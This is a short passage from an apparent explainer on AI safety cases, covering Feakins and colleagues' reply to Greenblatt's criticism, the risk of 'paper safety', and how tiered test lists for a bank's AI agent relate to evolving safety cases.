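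Feakins and colleagues also discuss a criticism from Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment. He thinks that writing a safety case harms developers' reasoning, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that the bank's agent is safe may indeed stop looking for risks once the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers writing a proper case collect evidence about risks from the start of development, and warn that a badly done case becomes "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. A tier list offers some protection because the person writing the argument cannot leave out the malicious messages or the independent test writers.

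The tiers and safety cases are in some tension. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, since standards are rigid and a safety case should change with the system. A bank could still use the tiers as a minimum and let the safety case go further. If a new trick appeared in the fraud reports, the bank would add it to the safety case and test the agent against it that week, even though the Tier 4 list had not changed.
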